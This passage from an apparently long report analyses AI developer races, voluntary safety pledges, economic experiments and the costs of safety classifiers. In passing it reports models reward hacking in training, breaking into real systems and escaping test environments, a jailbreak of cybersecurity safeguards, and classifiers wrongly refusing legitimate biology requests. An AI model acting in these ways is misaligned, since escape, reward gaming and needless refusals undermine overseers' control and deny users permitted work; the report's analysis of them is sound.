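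Gan shows that rivals respond to one developer's small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps in any case. With three developers that threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio in his example. With four it is 8, and if the ratio is below that, the others would speed up. It would not help if all three developers in his example merely promised to adopt the common share, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

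### More safety research without a limit on speed

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, whose controls and audits don't limit how fast a developer works. In the model, each signatory therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord, and the race continues.

The accord could still reduce risk if it led developers to do more safety research. But if every developer had to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, racing developers would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that probability to 4.1 per cent. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25 per cent gain would reduce risk to 63 per cent if developers kept the same pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66 per cent.

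The 53.6 per cent figure needs some caution, because a developer that spends 75 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 25 per cent on safety has none left for customers. Gan's developers can do this because their payoff excludes revenue during the takeoff period, but a real company would run short of money. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. Because it leaves out this revenue, it also counts no loss when developers move computing power from customers to safety, so it can measure the loss from delay but not from the safety work itself.

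Making the four layers compulsory would not change the result, because the law would still let each company choose its own speed. Apart from a common rule, the race in the model slows only if every developer publishes its capability findings at once. Then nobody can get ahead, and moving faster no longer helps a developer win the prize. Gan admits that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

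*Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers disclose how they are governed. The first developer to do so would give up little, because the proposal doesn't require it to slow down or reveal what its models can do. The accord is similar. Its signatories pay for auditors and staff time, and they might recover that money from customers. They don't have to slow down, and the losses from doing so would be the hardest to recover.

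### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's main inputs are assumptions rather than estimates. He took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, and he describes the numbers as judgments used to illustrate a scenario. He then chose κ so that racing developers would put 50 per cent of their computing power into research. He acknowledges that this choice partly builds in the large role of the prize. The calculation shows that something other than the discount rate and the shared danger must explain such a fast race in this scenario.

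Gan also refits the model to a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay if it removes 1.7 per cent of cumulative danger, which is 6.9 times what the common rule requires, compared with 33 times before the refit. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Removing the contest for the prize closes 69 per cent of this gap if it is removed first, but 44 per cent when averaged over both orders of removal. By that average, most of the gap comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

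If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ produces the 50 per cent research share, because impatience and each developer's disregard for the danger to the others would together push developers above that share even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that his figure should be higher than the surveys' because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens, but the surveys give some reason to doubt even the 25 per cent case.

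Market structure matters just as much. With κ unchanged, if the prize were worth a quarter of everything at stake instead of half, racing developers' research share would fall from 50 to about 8 per cent and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent. If the prize were worth three-quarters, they would race as fast as they could. A late developer loses less when customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later.

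The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured this. If developers learned nothing in the extra months, the delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

### Rivals that watch and respond

In Gan's model, developers choose their research shares once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold represents the most capable model that current safety methods can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than firms can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms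 face a growing or constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

The firms can either race, which means going at full speed whatever happens, or pace, which means moving up with the threshold once they are level. A leader that paces waits for its rival to catch up, although it may first race a little further.

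In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each unit of capability adds 2 to the logarithm of a firm's own profit and subtracts 1 from its rival's, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, each gains half a unit more capability per unit of time than if both paced, so profits grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the danger is below 0.5 per unit of time, the extra growth outweighs it, and both firms prefer to race.

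If one firm races regardless, its rival weighs the danger against the gain from its own extra speed, which is ½ × 2 = 1. When the danger is above 1, a leader does better to stay at the threshold for a while, even though the other firm is catching up. Racing at all costs is then no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour).

| Danger of an endless race, as a constant rate | Equilibrium when firms see each other's progress | Pacing when progress stays hidden until deployment |
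|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Impossible |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Possible if the firms deploy soon enough |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Possible however long they wait |

High shared danger can therefore make restraint self-enforcing. A firm that carries on alone above the threshold risks its own profits as well as its rival's, so the firm that slows down can rely on the other's self-interest. A leader that slows down still loses its lead as its rival catches up, but it doesn't lose the market, whereas Alder very nearly does in Gan's model.

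In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is 0.9, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, and even this 1.5 per cent loss is enough to keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can sustain pacing here if each threatens to race forever once either stops pacing.

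Advances in safety research have opposite effects in the two models. In Gan's model, they lead developers to race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they make the threshold rise faster, so developers gain less by getting ahead of it and pacing is easier to sustain.

### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys it. Its rival can't observe the model, and so can't respond to it, until deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up during this delay builds a lead that the rival can't win back, because once the rival finds out, both go at full speed.

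In the example with a constant danger of 0.9, honest pacing is worth 0.40. If the delay lasts 0.3 units of time, the formula gives secretly racing a value of about 0.38, so a developer does better by pacing honestly. If the delay lasts a full unit, secretly racing is worth about 0.41 and the arrangement fails. The two values are equal at a delay of about 0.6. When progress is hidden, racing can also be an equilibrium at every level of danger, including the levels at which visible progress rules it out.

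Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about permanent stops. It finds that if two rational firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they will end the race before the danger outweighs a firm's gain from going further alone. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When firms have an intermediate level of trust that their rival will stop, faster detection can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

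*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause and watch each other for secret advances. The agreement is worth keeping only while each country has time to respond to a breach, and growing computing power shortens that time. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

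The models disagree mainly because Gan's three developers fix their research shares in advance, and he lists responsive strategies among the things that could change his results. Alder's slowdown can't be a signal to Birch, or part of a bargain with it, if Birch has no chance to react later. The models also treat danger differently. In Gan's, each developer contributes a third of the danger, so Alder's restraint always helps a little. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a pause by the one behind makes nobody safer.

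Real developers can watch one another and change their plans, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach. But the firms in their main model agree on how great the danger is, and real developers may not. A company that thinks the risk is small would see itself as being in the range where firms race, whatever its rivals believed.

High danger may also fail to stop a race if the loser gets very little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later, and describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number, firms race for human-level AI despite a negative expected payoff. Restraint seems to be self-enforcing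 only when there are few competitors and coming second is still worth something.

It also needs each developer to know what the others have built but not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside a developer and tracking its internal research, could shorten or remove the delay before rivals find out. The accord's auditors will also work with internal information, but as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Unless someone does, Birch learns nothing new about Alder's unreleased models.

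## Experiments on voluntary contributions and on paying for safer products

In the models of pledges and races, each firm works out its own payoff and acts on it. Experimenters can set the payoffs, pay people according to their choices and observe what they do. Some experiments test whether people will pay for a shared benefit when others can enjoy it for free, and others test whether buyers will pay more for a safer or more ethical product. The participants are students, online volunteers and shoppers, usually with a few pounds or euros at stake, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what a company's board would do with billions.

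### Paying while somebody else stays out

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would sign an agreement that binds only those who sign it. They recruited 164 people at the University of Amsterdam and put them in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put some into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot gave each of the four players 0.4 points. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 points for every point contributed, while the group gained 0.6 overall.

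In most groups, players could first volunteer for a binding agreement. The volunteers learned how many others had volunteered, and any of them could then veto the agreement. If nobody did, each member had to contribute all 20 points, and the members split a running cost of 2 points. The table omits that cost and shows the case where outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
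|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Four | 32 | – |

In the four-player game, a player who joins the agreement alone loses 12 points and gives each of the others 8. If three join, each gains 4 points and the outsider gains 24. Theory of the kind Dawson and Segerson applied to polluters predicts that three players will sign and accept the fourth staying out. But when three players volunteered, they went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when all four volunteered.

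Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a sense of fairness. But any one of the three volunteers could veto an agreement. If the three decided independently, a 23 per cent success rate means that each accepted about 61 per cent of the time, so a minority may have blocked a majority who were willing to let an outsider benefit without contributing.

Players also lost little by refusing. Without an agreement, they still contributed 4.2 points on average and ended with about 22.5, less than a point below what three members would each have earned. In another version, where each point in the pot returned 0.65 points to every player, refusing left them nearly 5 points worse off by the same calculation. Three volunteers still went ahead only 37 per cent of the time, which makes the fairness explanation more convincing.

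With the 0.4 return, the option to form an agreement raised players' average contribution from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the groups without the option, contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. With the 0.65 return, players contributed 14.1 points on average with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the main versions, the computer took each member's 20 points automatically. The White House accord has no such mechanism, and its signatories set deadlines even though Microsoft and Amazon hadn't signed. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Amsterdam results, because a company that can decide how thorough its own audit will be gives up much less by signing than a player who must hand over everything.

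### Agreements that bind only once enough members join

Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*). The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, needed ratification by 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of emissions in 1990.

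Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested such clauses on 196 students in Hamburg. They used groups of four, 20 points a round and the 0.4 return, but charged no running cost and ran ten rounds instead of 20. In some groups, the agreement took effect only if all four players joined. In others, three were enough. The remaining groups tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a minimum of three.

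The clause changes what a player earns by staying out. Suppose three players have joined. If the agreement needs only three, the fourth earns 44 points by staying out and 32 by joining. If it needs all four, staying out earns only 20, so the fourth player can't gain by free riding. The other three also know that they will have to pay under the agreement only if everyone does.

| Rule | Rounds with an agreement | With four members | With three members | Average contribution |
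|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | – | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

Lowering the requirement to three members did not produce more agreements, and the differences in number are small enough to be due to chance. Under the three-member rule, one player usually stayed out of the agreement and contributed only 2.5 points on average. Players were also less likely to join after a round in which someone had stayed out.

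Still, three-member agreements formed in 35 per cent of rounds in Hamburg under the weaker rule, compared with 7 per cent in Amsterdam at the same return. One likely reason is that the Hamburg players couldn't veto an agreement after learning that somebody had stayed out. People may be more willing to accept a free rider if they must commit before knowing whether there will be one.

A developer could write the same kind of clause into a safety pledge. If Alder's pledge in the Cournot example binds it only once Birch and Cedar have signed too, Alder no longer risks losing sales to them. Alder then gains from signing if the probability of an industry-wide accident is above 19 per cent, down from 51 per cent when it acts alone.

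The clause also shifts more of the cost to customers, because developers can pass on more of an extra cost per unit when they all face it than when only one does. If Cedar refuses to sign, Alder has no obligation to add any safeguards, so the clause protects Alder from bearing the cost alone partly by risking that the safeguards are not added.

Even with only four players, the strict rule failed in 43 per cent of rounds, and in a larger group more people could hold out. Failed talks can also do harm. Kesternich, Gallier and Sturm let groups vote on a rule for sharing the burden of a public good. Groups that agreed on a rule did better, but cooperation collapsed in groups that failed to agree, and they did worse than groups that had only ever had voluntary contributions.

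### Safe and unsafe choices in a race

Speed plays no part in the contribution games, but it does in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The researchers paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

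A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied won 50 each. But a winner who had used unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had used unsafe development, multiplied by the maximum probability, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The payoffs below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

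| Maximum risk | Both always safe, each | Both always unsafe, each | One always safe, one always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 and 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 and 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 and 12.2 |

A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival ends up with 5.4 units instead of 59, or 11 pence instead of £1.18 at the experiment's exchange rate.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose safe development more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. The 10 per cent version came later and had a different mix of players (69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two), so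 the risk level may not explain all of the difference between its results and the others.

The 56.4 per cent need not reflect recklessness, because a player can still gain by edging ahead even when the winner faces a severe risk. Two players who are always unsafe at that level of risk lose almost everything, but a player whose rival is always safe can win the prize with one unsafe round. Over nine rounds, that one unsafe choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and is worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

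Players tended to follow their opponents, which is the most important finding for voluntary commitments. When a player had chosen safe in the previous round and the two were about level, the odds of choosing unsafe were roughly 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. This would mean that the adopter matches the non-adopter, rather than the reverse. However, in another regression, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the increase was about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance.

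The claim in the paper's title has even weaker support. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices after rounds in which both players had been safe, but the result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model ruins all three developers. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about competitive pressure, but none about free-riding on a rival's safety work.

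### What AI users say they would pay for

Customers might share the cost of a developer's safety commitments even if rivals won't. A limited search found no experiment in which buyers chose between an AI product with tested safeguards against severe risks and one without them. The closest studies are about privacy, trust and certification.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then calculated the price difference that would affect people's choices as much as each feature did. Keeping human reviewers out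 had the highest value, at $11.20 a month.

Respondents did not have to pay, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. Zou also left the "neither" answers out of the calculation, so the $11.20 reflects how people choose between plans, not whether they would buy one. Only 25 per cent of the ChatGPT users in the survey had a paid personal plan. A developer that budgeted for $11.20 from every user would probably collect less.

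*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. People bid for a label on a personalised AI service, and their average bid was close to the amount that made economic sense given what a data leak would cost them. But the label guaranteed that no leak would occur, and no auditor can promise that a frontier model will never cause harm. Evidence on weaker assurances is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites research in which seals on shopping websites raised customers' trust, but also a 2024 study that found AI certification labels had no effect.

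Trust may also increase the number of paying customers without increasing what each will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for everyday tasks and work, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month (an odds ratio of about 1.5). Among those willing to pay, trust made no significant difference to the amount. If safeguards work the same way, an adopter would recover their cost by winning more paying customers. That would cover a fixed cost, such as an audit, more easily than the cost of a filter, which grows with every user.

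### Fair Trade coffee and purchases with real money

Unlike a privacy guarantee, which protects the buyer, a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects strangers. In this it resembles Fair Trade coffee, which promises growers better terms but gives the shopper the same drink. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment that recorded customers' purchases in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10 per cent when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one.

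The economists also raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8 per cent increase. Sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent after a 9 per cent increase, so revenue from it fell by about 24 per cent. The seller could therefore pass on an ethical cost to buyers of the more expensive coffee, but would have lost heavily by trying to do so with buyers of the cheaper one. Similarly, an AI developer with cautious, well-funded customers may be able to pass on the cost of a safety commitment, while one that sells cheap access to start-ups may lose heavily if it tries.

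Coffee is a favourable case because the label doesn't make the product worse. A safeguard that slows answers or refuses legitimate requests does, so buyers must value the added safety more than what they lose before they will pay a premium. Companies may also behave differently from shoppers. A bank's purchasing department spends far more, faces lawsuits and regulators, and might insist on an audit that no consumer would pay for.

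*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, used real purchases to measure what people would pay for AI assistants. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost price bought it at that price. Because bids couldn't change the price, participants had no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay. The same procedure would give a much better estimate of how much an adopter could recover if the bidders were people who buy software for companies and the assistants differed in their safeguards against severe misuse.

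## What safety measures cost the developers that take them

The cost of a safety measure partly determines whether customers would pay enough to cover it, and that cost can change quickly. Anthropic's first published filter for dangerous questions added almost a quarter to the computing power needed to answer a query, and a year later its replacement added about 1 per cent. Developers have published much less about their spending on staff, security and outside testing. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, and other developers' costs may differ.

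### Computing power for misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers, blocking any that look dangerous. It uses computing power on every exchange, including the great majority that are harmless.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports computing costs and refusal rates for two generations of classifiers. The first, from 2025, added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The second would add roughly 1 per cent to computing costs on traffic to the model Claude Opus 4. In a month of testing on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

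*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power its safety classifiers use. Anthropic first replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, which stopped more attacks but used 50 per cent more computing power. It then added a less demanding classifier to screen traffic first, so that only about a tenth reached the combined one. Finally, it replaced the screening classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra computing power because it reuses calculations that the protected model already makes while writing its answer.

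| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one second | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing figures are consistent, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent overhead is about 0.8 per cent, but the refusal figures are not. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop, while the side-by-side comparison shows a 32 per cent drop, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. The last step, which saved the most computing power relative to the design before it, also made refusals slightly more common.

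Other kinds of monitoring may cost more. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for a customer, and acknowledges that this has a significant computing cost. It gives no figure. A monitor that follows an AI agent through a long task must process far more text than a filter on a single chemistry question, so Anthropic's 1 per cent may understate the cost of monitoring agents.

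### Requests refused by mistake

At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a classifier wrongly refuses one query in 2,000, which most users would never notice. These mistakes mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first generation wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26 per cent from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce wrong refusals by spending more on computing power.

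Refusal rates also vary between models from the same developer. In a test on genetic sequences, *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38 per cent of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet and Opus each refused about 80 per cent of the toxin sequences, and Haiku refused none. Opus therefore refused nearly as many toxin sequences as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless ones.

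When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It accepted a very high rate of mistakes rather than hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier that screened these queries. An update in August cut the diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

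After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The classifier therefore inconvenienced customers while blocking little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

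Refusals can also damage a model's public ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93 to 56 per cent when its safeguards interfered, moving it from second place to 94th. The effect was much smaller on longer agent tasks, where its overall pass rate was 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent on the tasks it answered itself. A drug company choosing a model would have good reason to care about the lower science score, but a law firm probably wouldn't.

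Anthropic charges customers for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It does not charge for blocks at that stage in most other categories. Anthropic says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but biologists whose legitimate questions are blocked also pay it.

### Staff and security

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences against hackers and its own AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

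Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, up about 170 per cent in a year. The 150 engineers were 3 per cent of that total, or perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of the smaller workforce in April. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year and the work took three months, the reassignment cost about $38 million in staff time. The delayed features may have cost more, but Anthropic has published no estimate.

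Part of the effort went into protecting model weights. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to them, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It did not say what any of this cost. Not all of this spending would count as a compliance cost, because a company whose models are worth billions would protect them from theft even without a safety pledge. Nor would all the spending on engineers who worked on reliability, because customers want reliability anyway.

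Safety work during training also overlaps with ordinary quality control, because a model that cheats on its tasks may be dangerous and is also a worse product. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems.

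### Outside testing, audits and legal compliance

Testing a classifier is cheap by these standards. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost about $350,000, excluding pay for the staff who ran the programme.

Taxpayers fund some of the testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK government's AI Security Institute with improving the company's systems. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with US government evaluators and to provide what it calls a significant amount of computing power.

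Private evaluators may have to spend more too. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter rules. Under these rules, evaluators should try to break out of their own test environment before using it, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the model continuously. They bear the added cost unless Anthropic pays them more.

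A limited search found no official or scholarly estimate of what it costs to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or the frontier AI laws in California and New York, though official estimates would help check the figures above. The search also found no published fee for auditing a frontier developer, so the cost of the White House accord's audits is unknown, as is whether a small developer would pay much less than a large one.

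### Spending that also lowers rivals' costs

Only the developer pays for the computing its classifiers use and loses customers whose requests they refuse, but its research can also benefit competitors. Anthropic published its classifier method, and by July 2026 *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) had offered a classifier of the same type with downloadable weights.

Publishing the method makes cost matching cheaper, but it isn't cost recovery because it returns no money to Anthropic. If a large buyer required every supplier to have such a classifier, a competitor could start with the 1 per cent design instead of repeating the research that led to it, though it would still have to train and test its own version. A business that builds on another company's closed model couldn't use the probe, which is the cheapest part, because the probe needs access to the model's internal calculations.

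Information about failures can also help rivals. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test environment prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests in July. Anthropic found three incidents and later used details OpenAI had published to build simulations for studying the problem. OpenAI bore the embarrassment and legal risk of the disclosure. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), which could save each company from developing its own.

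Developers come closest to a joint safety budget through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October, the four companies and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. Anthropic alone took in $10 million in revenue about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A limited search found no figures for the Forum's membership fees or annual spending, which would give a fuller picture.

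### A classifier compared with a month's delay

Anthropic's choice to launch Fable 5 with broad biology filters rather than wait makes financial sense if delay costs more than a classifier. A rough calculation can test this for computing costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.29 billion. Based on those figures, suppose that:

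- a developer spends $400 million a month on serving customers before it adds a classifier;
- its revenue is $2.7 billion a month, and it keeps 85 cents of each extra dollar after serving costs;
- a new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, and the old models keep selling if it is late;
- the new model has a commercial life of six months, and a month's delay costs one month of the extra revenue but no customers permanently.

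The 10 per cent and the six months are guesses. The serving bill is also approximate, because Anthropic's reported figure probably already includes the cost of some classifiers.

| Measure | Cost over six months |
|---|---|
| Classifier with 23.7% overhead | $569 million |
| Classifier with 1% overhead | $24 million |
| One month's delay | $230 million |

With the 2025 overhead, waiting a month would cost the developer less than the classifier, if the wait made the classifier unnecessary. With the 2026 overhead, the classifier costs about a tenth as much as the delay, and it remains cheaper as long as the new model would raise revenue by more than about 1 per cent. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of almost $5.7 billion a month, the delay would cost about twice as much, though the serving bill would presumably be higher too.

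The classifier costs more if the developer has no spare computing power. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. If the developer can't buy more computing power, raise prices or take capacity from research, a 1 per cent overhead means serving about 1 per cent fewer requests. Over six months it would lose about $160 million in revenue, which is much closer to the cost of the delay. A 23.7 per cent overhead would cost it about $3.1 billion.

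The lower overhead also changes the result of the Cournot example, in which Alder's pledge added 8 to a unit cost of 20 and cut its profit by 51 per cent. If the whole unit cost of 20 is for computing power, a 23.7 per cent overhead cuts Alder's profit by 32 per cent, and a 1 per cent overhead cuts it by 1.5 per cent. At the lower overhead, Alder could afford to adopt this one safeguard alone, even if neither customers nor rivals shared the computing cost. It might still lose biologists and security companies to Birch by wrongly refusing their requests.

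### Why company accounts do not show safety spending

In its accounts, Anthropic divides its costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. The cost of running a classifier probably falls under the first, while safety research falls under the second. According to Tom's Hardware, all of the company's work draws on one pool of computing power, and the company doesn't explain in its prospectus how it divides that pool between customers and research. Anthropic also says that many of its safety goals need large efforts involving people from many departments, whose ordinary work appears in the same accounts.

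Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate what share of its research budget goes to safety, and these figures don't support claims that the share is fixed. Any estimate would also depend heavily on whether it included work like the February training fix, which made the model both safer and more useful.

Companies can have reasons to overstate or understate their own figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's share prospectus plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, which investors might welcome. The August account of the 150 engineers came a month after Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, when it had good reason to emphasise how much it was doing.

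Outsiders can compare how often different developers' models refuse harmless requests by sending each model the same set. The computing and staff time that safety measures require are much harder to check without internal records.

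## What rivals and customers did when one developer bore a cost alone

A company's internal costs are hard to check from outside, but its competitors and customers mostly respond in public. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 show some of these responses, but the adopter in each was either Anthropic or OpenAI, so they can't show how a smaller developer would fare. Most of the accounts come from the two companies or from people who want them to do more. After July 2026, every large developer was reacting to the same accident at OpenAI, so it is hard to tell whether a rival changed its behaviour because of a commitment or the accident.

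### Promises that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic once promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise.

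Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4 as of July) why it withdrew its promise to pause. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to pause alone.

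The argument is plausible, but it doesn't hold in every model of a race. In Gan's model, a catastrophe becomes less likely even if only one developer almost stops. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to drop the promise, whether or not the argument is right.

The current policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| If this happens | Anthropic promises to |
|---|---|
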